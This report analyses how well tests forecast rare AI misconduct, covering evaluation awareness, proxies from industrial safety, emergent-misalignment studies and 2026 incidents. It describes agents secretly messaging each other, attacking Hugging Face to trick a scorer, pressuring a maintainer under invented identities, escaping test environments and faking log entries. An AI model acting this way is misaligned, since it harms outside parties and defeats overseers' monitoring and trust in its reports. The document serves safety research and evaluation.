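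Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its three days of testing were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. In OpenAI's repeated coding tasks, awareness of being tested appeared in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the tasks came from real work and OpenAI had tried to make the simulation faithful. When a judge model compared each simulated run with the original, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

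Counting written remarks misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words. To study this, researchers trained models to add type hints, which are notes in a program about the kind of data it handles, during tests but not in ordinary use. The hints were meant to show whether a model treats a situation as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes cases in which the model added the hints although its reasoning didn't mention a test. Because the researchers trained this habit deliberately, the cases show that silent awareness is possible but not how common it is. Researchers can also look for it in a model's internal activity, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that such measurements may reflect the format of the prompt instead.

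### How much awareness could distort a result

Awareness matters for a forecast only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of the runs and misbehaves at a rate c when it does, but at a rate b when it takes the situation for real. The tester observes

ac + (1 − a)b.

In the most worrying case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so c is zero and the real rate b is the observed rate divided by 1 − a. The real rate is twice the observed rate if the model recognises half the tests, and a hundred times the observed rate if it recognises 99% of them. For the false labels, an observed rate of 0.17% would mean a real rate of 0.34% with half the tests recognised and 17% with 99% recognised. The remarks Apollo counted suggest a share near one half, if that share applies to this task, but the true share could be much higher. Moderate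 awareness therefore causes limited error in a forecast, but nearly universal awareness makes the test almost useless.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested, and that the size and direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied between models. Schoen and colleagues found that the rate of covert actions changed when they inserted thoughts about being tested into models' reasoning or removed them. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but this is only a correlation, and a scenario that looks more like a trap might cause both. Deckenbach and colleagues add that what models learn about tests during training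 may make them safer in tests even when they never mention being tested.

OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested affected the results by excluding every repeated task in which either model had mentioned being tested. On the remaining tasks, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Awareness that the models mentioned therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't mention still could.

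In AISI's study, the concern was instead that the test might exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about whether parts of its surroundings were simulated, was sometimes right, and at times gave this as its reason for attacking. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody would be hurt, the 29.2% rate is misleadingly high. AISI had found this problem in an earlier version of the test, in which 60 of 499 runs (12%) contained the behaviour, and then made the simulation more realistic. The rate in the later version was higher, although one would expect it to be lower if the model attacked mainly because it had spotted flaws. This is weak evidence, because the two versions may have differed in other ways and counted slightly different acts. Souly and colleagues consider the effect of simulation awareness an open question.

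### Suspicion that follows the opportunity

Better simulations are the obvious remedy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes staged scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. But realism can't remove every clue, because a rare opportunity is itself a clue. Suppose one in a million real tasks gives an agent the chance to do something drastic, and one in 10,000 of all its tasks is a test offering the same chance. Then about 100 of every 101 such opportunities are tests. An agent that knew these proportions would suspect a test even if the simulation were flawless.

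This is less damaging than it sounds, because an agent that reasons this way will be just as suspicious on the one real occasion in 101. If suspicion makes it behave well, it will behave well there too. The tests are misleading only if the agent can tell them from real use. The useful figure for a tester is therefore the difference between how often a model suspects a test during tests and how often it does so in real use. The share of suspicious test runs is much less informative by itself.

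A model's suspicions can also be mistaken. Souly and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-6 Astra claimed that a file's digital fingerprint was probably fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. Within a single run, the model often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. According to OpenAI, other developers' models had also wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions in real incidents.

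A model's mistaken belief that its work is only an exercise is then one more situation in the sum, with its own w and q. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of its w. In the original coding tasks, which employees had given to earlier models as real work, 0.76% of the records showed signs that the model thought it was being tested. Employees may really have been running tests in some of those cases. But even if the model was wrong in only a tenth of them, the situation would arise about 760 times in a million tasks, far more often than most of the situations that testers stage.

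## Judging whether minor misconduct warns of serious misconduct

Staged scenarios take a lot of work and cover only the situations somebody thought of. Mild misconduct is much easier to measure. A model that exaggerates its progress or skips a check may do so in several runs in every hundred, so a short test gives a steady rate. If one lasting tendency produces both the mild acts and the severe ones, a tester can use the mild rate as a proxy for the severe rate, which is harder to measure.

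### The case for a proxy

Epstein compares acts with test questions. In this comparison, a severe act is a question that the test seldom includes, and a teacher can often guess from a student's other answers whether the student would have answered it correctly.

Proxies also have a statistical advantage. In the earlier group of models, whose rates of a harmful act average 1 in 10,000, a 1,000-run test correlated with the long-run totals at only about .30. Suppose the same models commit some mild act in 2% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 2%. By the same formulas, 1,000 runs measure the mild rate with a reliability of .95. If the true mild and severe rates correlate at c, the results of the mild test correlate with the severe rates at about .98 × c. The mild test therefore predicts the severe rate better than the direct test does whenever c is above about .31, which is a modest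 requirement. A single set of runs can often measure both rates.

Testers also need separate evidence for c, the correlation between mild and severe rates across models. If mild and severe acts have separate causes, c is close to zero, and even a very reliable mild rate predicts almost nothing about the severe one. A perfect correlation would only let a tester rank the models by severe rate. To estimate whether a model with a mild rate of 2% has a severe rate of one in a thousand or one in a billion, the tester would also have to know the ratio between the two rates.

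### Matching the proxy to the act

Psychologists met a similar problem when they used attitude questionnaires to predict behaviour. Armitage and Christian describe a 1937 study in which Corey found that even an established, reliable attitude scale correlated with behaviour at only .02. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen argued in 1975 that researchers were often using broad attitudes, such as an attitude to religion, to predict specific acts, such as going to church.

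*Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) describes both attitudes and behaviour by four elements: the action, its target, the context and the time. Its review of earlier studies found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only where at least the action and the target matched. To predict whether somebody will exercise in the gym next week, a researcher should ask about exercising in the gym next week, not about health in general.

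A broad measure can still predict a broad total, as Buss and Craik's questionnaires did for a tally of 25 dominant acts. An overall safety score may therefore be a fair guide to how much trouble of all kinds a model will cause in a year. But if a tester fears that an agent will erase a company's backups, the rate at which it deletes temporary files or old logs without permission would be a closer match. Rude replies involve a different action and a different target. The parallel with attitudes is loose, because here both the predictor and the outcome are acts, but the same reasoning applies.

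A mild act that closely matches the severe one is usually rarer than misconduct in general, so its rate is harder to measure reliably. Suppose models delete minor files without permission in 0.1% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1% across models. A test of 1,000 runs per model then has a reliability of .50. If the true rate of these deletions correlates with the severe rate at .7, the test result correlates with the severe rate at about .50. A broad misconduct score with a reliability of .95 but a true correlation of .4 would correlate with the severe rate at .39, so in this example the matched act is the better proxy despite its lower reliability.

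### Heinrich's triangle

Industrial safety managers have treated minor incidents as a proxy for serious ones for most of a century. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich published a study based on work with around 1,500 organisations. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many managers took this ratio, usually drawn as a triangle, to mean that preventing the accidents at the bottom would also prevent the deaths at the top.

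The ratio doesn't imply this, even if it is correct. Suppose a factory has hundreds of slips on wet floors, a few of which cause serious injuries, and also has a boiler with a faulty valve. Drier floors will prevent minor accidents and some serious ones, but they won't make the boiler any less likely to explode.

Critics have also questioned the ratio. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Fred Manuele, who wrote a book about Heinrich's claims, found that Heinrich had changed the figures in later editions without explanation. Nobody can check the figures because the original records are not available. A study of healthcare found no fixed ratio. Researchers also disagree about whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes.

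Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next, using data on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Every kind of accident predicted a death when considered separately. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each additional reportable accident without an injury raised them by 8%.

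Large mines have more accidents of every kind because people work more hours there. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of accident, the figure for disabling injuries fell from 6.6 to 1.37, and the figure for accidents without injury fell from 8% to 2%. Injuries that led to lost working days, and lesser reportable injuries, no longer predicted deaths. Testers of AI models can be misled in the same way if some models work on longer tasks than others, because longer tasks offer more opportunities for every kind of misconduct.

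The accidents without injury may have kept some predictive value because they include events such as explosions, roof falls and long-burning fires, which resemble a fatal accident more closely than a twisted ankle does. Mines must report these events even if nobody is hurt. This explanation fits the finding about matching, though a 2% increase in the odds is small.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

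The investigators found that a very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the danger of a major accident. In July 2004, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. But leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and three people died at the site that same year. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might be the best ever.

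Injury rates mostly reflect frequent accidents such as falls. The explosion had other causes, including faulty instruments, tired operators and an outdated vent system that the company had never connected to a flare. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, similarly found that BP had greatly improved its injury rates and had mistaken this for evidence that it was controlling the larger hazards. According to Insurance Journal (2012), the Chemical Safety Board later found the same focus on injury rates at BP and its drilling contractor before the Macondo oil rig disaster.

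Texas City had better proxies, in earlier events that matched the disaster in action, target and context. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and stayed there for more than an hour in nearly half. The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, but BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any of its databases. The investigators described the errors of March 2005 as more serious than those in earlier start-ups but similar in kind.

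The investigators picked out these warnings after they knew which tower had overflowed. Other refineries may have overfilled towers for years without an explosion, and an investigation of one accident cannot show how often that happens. Anyone using overfilled towers to predict explosions would need to know this base rate.

The injury rate also affected managers' bonuses. The refinery completed 95% of its planned improvements to major-hazard safety in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and a safety manager observed that the decline came after the completion rate was dropped from the bonus formula in 2003. The site's own plan for 2005 warned that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences, so a falling injury rate could partly reflect unreported injuries. AI developers face a similar problem if they train a model to avoid the mild acts that they use to predict serious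 ones. The rate of mild acts will fall, but the model may have learned only to avoid those particular acts.

### Narrow training that spreads

The best evidence that different kinds of misconduct can share a cause in language models is emergent misalignment, described earlier, in which narrow training leads to broader bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and advocating wiping out humanity.

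Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected for interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point than deliberately bad examples. A model reward hacks when it exploits a flaw in how its training scores it, for example by making a program pass its tests without working properly. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack in real training environments for coding went on to do worse things that nobody had trained it to do, including attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. After safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked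 as an agent, so a tester who relied on its chat answers would have missed the problem.

OpenAI researchers saw a more limited spread from reward hacking. In an appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared two versions of o3-mini during training. The version that hacked its rewards became more deceptive about its tools, while the other became less so. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Taylor and colleagues found weak or no spread from reward hacking in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

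Other attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have also given very different rates. Schreiber and Goldstein cite the GPT-4o and Qwen figures below from earlier studies, and the Llama figure comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Because the questions and judges differed, the rates are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Narrow training | Misaligned answers to other questions |
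|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 6% or 20%, depending on the questions |
| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | About 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bad medical advice | 0 to 9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7% (0% before training) |

The two results for Qwen3-32B show that one kind of misconduct can spread widely in a model while another does not spread at all. A tester would therefore have to know which mild acts are connected to the severe ones in that model.

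Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, with more than a million answers. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. They trained each open model twice with different random seeds, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so in only one run, although both runs used the same examples.

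Their records from different stages of training are even more useful for judging proxies. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, but its answers to other questions were not detectably worse than the comparison model's. They became much worse later in training. A test of its code alone would therefore hardly have distinguished two versions that behaved very differently on other questions.

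Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success separating the two. They tried different training schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while behaving better on broad questions. The results may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured success by skill at the task, which can level off while the fit to the training data is still improving.

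Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow sets of examples. Using 3,202 test items, they separately measured eight behaviours, ranging from flattery and invented facts to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different mixes of these behaviours, so the overall rate cannot show whether a model mostly flatters people or mostly gives dangerous help. Domingues and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

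These experiments show that deliberately training a model in one kind of misconduct can increase other kinds too. But mild misconduct can serve as a proxy for severe misconduct only if, among models developed in the ordinary way, those with more mild misconduct also have more severe misconduct.

### Comparing ordinary models

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, came closer to testing this. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from mild ones, such as agreeing too readily with the user, to severe ones, such as sabotaging a long project. A judge model scored each response from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

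Scores for any two behaviours had an average correlation of .54 across the models, and 95% of the correlations were positive. A general factor, like the general ability that psychologists infer from intelligence tests, accounted for 60% of the variation, and the next largest factor accounted for 8%. Petrova and Burden suggested that a general score might predict a model's scores on untested behaviours. These results are the most direct support so far for applying Epstein's principle to misconduct by AI models.

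Petrova and Burden found one exception, self-preservation, which covers severe acts such as resisting shutdown. It correlated with the general factor at −.11. They took this to mean that better models show less self-preserving behaviour, but on a scale where 5 is exemplary, a negative correlation seems to mean the opposite. Either way, the general factor accounts for only about 1% of the differences between models in self-preservation, so the other 36 behaviours together barely help predict it.

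Part of the general factor reflects how capable the models are. The factor correlated at .72 with an index of general capability in the 19 models for which Petrova and Burden had both figures. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, the average correlation between two behaviours would fall from .54 to roughly .33 among equally capable models. Capability plays much the same role here as hours worked in the mines, except that more capable models, which did better on these tests, can also do more damage when they misbehave.

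The study of manipulation described earlier gave a much weaker result, an average correlation of .055 between rankings in different environments. It compared only advanced models, whereas Petrova and Burden's models ranged from one that passed 43% of the scenarios to one that passed 90%. A wide range makes correlations higher, so their figure may overstate how well a proxy distinguishes between the few leading models a buyer or regulator would compare. Using the same judge for every behaviour could also have raised the correlations.

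The study shows that models that fail often in one kind of simulated conversation tend to fail often in others. It did not measure rare acts, such as those that occur once in 10,000 runs. Models averaged only 3.12 out of 5 on sabotage and 2.96 on strategic deception, so they often did badly.

### Testing a proxy

A tester can check a proxy by measuring the rates of both mild and severe misconduct in several models. The severe rate will usually have to come from staged scenarios, because ordinary runs would show too few severe acts. The tester should choose the mild measure before seeing the severe results. Anyone who tries fifty mild measures and picks the one that best matches the severe results will probably find a good match by chance.

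The severe scenarios also need to stay out of the models' training, because otherwise a low rate of severe misconduct may only show that a model learned those scenarios. A proxy can become less useful once people try to improve their score on it, as at Texas City, so a developer who trains against the mild acts has to check again afterwards whether they still predict the severe ones.

If the correlation between the mild and severe rates is low, splitting each test's runs into halves, as suggested earlier for the manipulation rankings, helps to show whether the results are noisy or the mild rate doesn't predict the severe one.

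The next step is to test the relation on models that were not used to find it. A tester could fit it on the models of eight developers, predict the severe rates for the ninth developer's models, and repeat this with each developer left out in turn. These predictions should be more accurate than those from a simpler measure, such as the model's general capability. Otherwise the mild acts add nothing to the prediction, just as lost-time injuries added nothing once Yorio and Moore knew the hours worked.

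The number of models limits what such a test can show. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation when the observed correlation is .54, assuming normally distributed data.

| Independent models | Compatible true correlations |
|---|---|
| 5 | −.65 to .96 |
| 9 | −.19 to .89 |
| 24 | .17 to .77 |
| 100 | .38 to .67 |

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so Petrova and Burden's 24 models may provide little more information than nine independent ones. With nine models, a correlation of .54 could occur even if there were no relation. Running each model more often doesn't solve this, because it adds no models.

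A developer can easily collect many checkpoints, which are saved versions from different stages of one model's training. But a hundred checkpoints still come from one model, so they can only show whether the mild rate rises before or after the severe rate as that model changes. If the mild rate reliably rises first, the developer can use it as an early warning during training. The developer should repeat the comparison with several random seeds, since Schreiber and Goldstein got different results from the same examples.

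A correlation can also hide the models that matter most, those with little mild misconduct but a high rate of severe misconduct. A tester should list every such exception. Even if there are none among 24 independent models, exceptions could still make up as many as about 12% of models, by the calculation behind the rule of three. A model that deliberately behaved well in small matters until a large opportunity arose would be an exception of this kind.

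A proxy that predicts staged acts may still predict real ones poorly. If the rate of mild misconduct correlates at .6 with the rate of serious misconduct in staged tests, and the staged rate correlates at .5 with the rate in actual use, the mild rate may correlate at only .3 with the rate in actual use. The direct test of 1,000 ordinary runs does at least as well.

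## Comparing estimates with incidents in use

Staged tests may predict real behaviour poorly, and the only way to find out is to compare a forecast with what the model later does, which is easy if somebody has kept the right records. In OpenAI's repeated coding tasks, a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in 34 of 54,218 runs. If real use resembles those tasks, the next million runs should produce about 630 flags, or between about 430 and 880 given the uncertainty in the original count. A developer who then found 50 flags, or 5,000, would know that the test had predicted real use poorly.

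Checking an estimate against incidents in use requires the number of tasks as well as the number of failures. Most of what became public in 2026 was incidents without task counts, and the two best-documented incidents happened during tests, not in ordinary use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Agents got onto the internet anyway and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use was mainly responsible.

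OpenAI let investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

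No test had estimated the chance of this attack. ExploitGym measures whether a model can hack, not whether it will attack somebody without permission, and OpenAI built a test for unauthorized attacks only after the incident. The attack surprised one of the people who investigated it, as Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* recounts.

There had been warnings that closely resembled the attack, as the overfilled towers resembled the explosion at Texas City. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in a shared software service in May. Some agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken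 administrator control of the shared service. It took the service offline, fixed the weakness and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The criticism seems fair, but a forecaster would also need to know how many similar episodes led to nothing worse.

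OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. During that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, became much more frequent.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the tasks' solutions. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the attackers wanted solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents could trick it.

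Many of the agents had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the hacking. But they had inferred from a published paper that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the answers would have passed.

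The two accounts of the motive overlap. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer in their written reasoning, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. AI agents classified the reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely. The attackers often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them.

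Knowing the motive helps a forecaster identify the situation in which the act occurs. Here an agent had an impossible task, a great deal of time and a way to reach other agents. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, and some were allowed far more reasoning than its customers can buy. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack forbidden systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. A rate measured in the research set-up could therefore be a hundred times too high for the products, even on the same tasks.

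### Seven hundred agents and one event

The 700 attackers cannot be turned into a precise rate. Wijk and colleagues report that "at least tens of thousands" of agents were launched, and OpenAI withheld some of the exact figures. If there were 20,000, then 3.5% of them attacked, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 3.2% to 3.8%. That interval is far too narrow, because the formula assumes that each agent acted independently.

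The agents strongly influenced one another. About 20% of those on the message board were taking part in the campaign against Hugging Face when one agent confirmed a way to read files on the company's servers, and the share then rose quickly to over 90%. Without that discovery, most of the 700 would probably have continued with other projects. For estimating how likely another such set of experiments is to end in an attack, the 700 are therefore closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. One event in one set of experiments is compatible with any probability from about 2.5% to 100%.

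An invented example shows how much communication can change a forecast. Suppose each agent has a 0.005% chance of finding a way into a forbidden system, and 90% of the agents it can reach then join in. Isolated agents would attack at a rate of 0.005%. In a group of 1,000 agents that can all reach one another, there is about a 5% chance that one finds a way in, and if one does, about 900 attack. The average rate per agent is about 4.4%, nearly 900 times the rate for isolated agents, even though about 95% of such groups contain no attack.

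A tester who ran 20 such groups would have a 37% chance of seeing no attack. Applying the rule of three to the 20,000 agents would then give an upper bound of 0.015%, about 300 times too low. Applying it to the 20 groups would give a loose but correct bound of 15% on the share of groups that end in an attack. Testers who run many copies at once therefore need to check that the copies are isolated, and should count a group as one trial if they are not.

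The 700 decisions still give a good estimate of how often these models join an attack when other agents are already carrying it out and sharing the tools. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. But the estimate applies to one message board, one target and mostly one model. Copies of a model also share whatever they learned in training. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training then reinforced the habit, so the copies might have behaved alike even if they had never exchanged a message.

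### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

The number of runs is also known for the other well-documented incident. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them access to the open internet and switching off the developers' hacking safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

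The share of runs with such an action is 10/122, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The 19 actions are the wrong figure to divide by 122, because several came from the same run. The results also differed greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
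| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall figure of 8% therefore depends on how many runs AISI happened to give Mythos 5. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol fits the 6.3% that AISI later measured in its simulated attacks, but it also fits so many other rates that it hardly tests that estimate.

These intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one line of activity by one agent. An agent also left public messages that offered to work with others on the same challenge and gave instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If this made the 122 runs equivalent to about 24 independent ones, the interval for all seven models would be roughly 1% to 27%.

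None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. AISI set a hard task and, in some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. Customers can't get these models in the configurations that AISI used, and AISI knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Converting the 8% into a rate for ordinary use would require knowing how often real tasks create similar conditions and how much the safeguards reduce the behaviour when switched on. AISI's runs do show that these actions can happen on the real internet, which a simulation cannot establish.

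### A release that testing stopped

Testing sometimes catches a problem before release. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This failure was presumably fairly common, since it showed up as unreliability in the company's own tests, and tests detect common failures well. A model that overstepped its limits once in a million runs would very probably have passed.

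Shelving the model also means that nobody will learn how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have overstepped in customers' hands, so the forecast can't be checked against use. The same is true whenever a test stops a release. Records from use include the models that passed their tests and then misbehaved, but not those that the tests rightly stopped. Judging testing only by incidents in use would therefore underrate it, while counting every shelved model as a disaster averted would overrate it.

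A limited trial among a developer's own staff, with safeguards on and people reading every serious alarm, could supply some of the missing evidence. It would still carry risk, since the attack on Hugging Face also began inside a company.

### Counts without the number of occasions

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over these incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27. The 80 cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

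One reported count is far higher. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm.

The counts differ partly because they use different units. The attack on Hugging Face can count as one incident, 700 agents or the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered. Each figure is valid, but a trend that mixes them is meaningless.

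Calculating a rate also requires the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened, which incident reports seldom give. Mills's sources said only that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. A total of 30,000 incidents would mean a rate of 10% over 300,000 runs but 0.1% over 30 million. Road safety researchers can calculate deaths per 100 million miles because they have estimates of the miles driven. AI incident reports reconstruct what led to a failure, so their writers have little reason to count the runs in which nothing happened. Developers may also regard the number of runs as a commercial secret. OpenAI, for example, withheld details of the scale of the ExploitGym experiments to protect its intellectual property.

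Some documents do give a rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Mills cites, reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. But the model could not solve the tasks in those runs without escaping, so, like AISI's staged rates, the figure is not a rate for ordinary use.

To let outsiders compare forecasts with incidents, a developer would have to publish at least the following:

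- The number of tasks and the hours of work, for each version of a model, with separate figures for training, testing, employees' work and customers' use.
- The conditions, including internet access, instructions and which safeguards were on.
- What counts as an incident, and whether failed attempts and deliberately provocative tests are included.
- How much of the record the developer searched, and what share of known cases its detector catches.
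- Which runs could influence one another, so that readers can count separate events.

Suppose a developer reported four separate events in 2 million tasks by its employees, found by a detector that catches 80% of such events. The estimated rate would be 4/(2,000,000 × 0.8), or 2.5 per million tasks, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 6.4 per million. A test-based forecast of one event per million tasks would be consistent with this record, but a forecast of one per 10 million would not. Without the number of tasks, the count of four events could not distinguish between the two forecasts.

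According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that investigators establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with what safeguards, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. Those facts would supply the conditions in the list above, but a forecaster would still need the number of tasks.

Outsiders could check some of these figures without the developer publishing all its data. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI has started a pilot programme to give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

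### How detection and disclosure change the count

The number of recorded incidents depends on how closely people monitor for them. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI first detected suspicious activity from the July attack. When an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes, according to California's complaint, although the training run continued for another two hours. With faster monitoring, OpenAI will probably record more incidents even if its agents misbehave less often.

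Searching old records has the same effect. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs for similar behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations disclosed further cases on the same day in August. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic found a fourth case of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission. A rise in reports after a famous incident may therefore be due more to increased searching than to the models' behaviour.

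Agents can also falsify the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in the attack records of at least 96 of about 1,300 agents. All the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they acknowledged that a more thorough fake might leave no trace. The records were so long that they relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes. If agents conceal their worst acts more skilfully, detectors will miss a larger share of those acts than of trivial ones.

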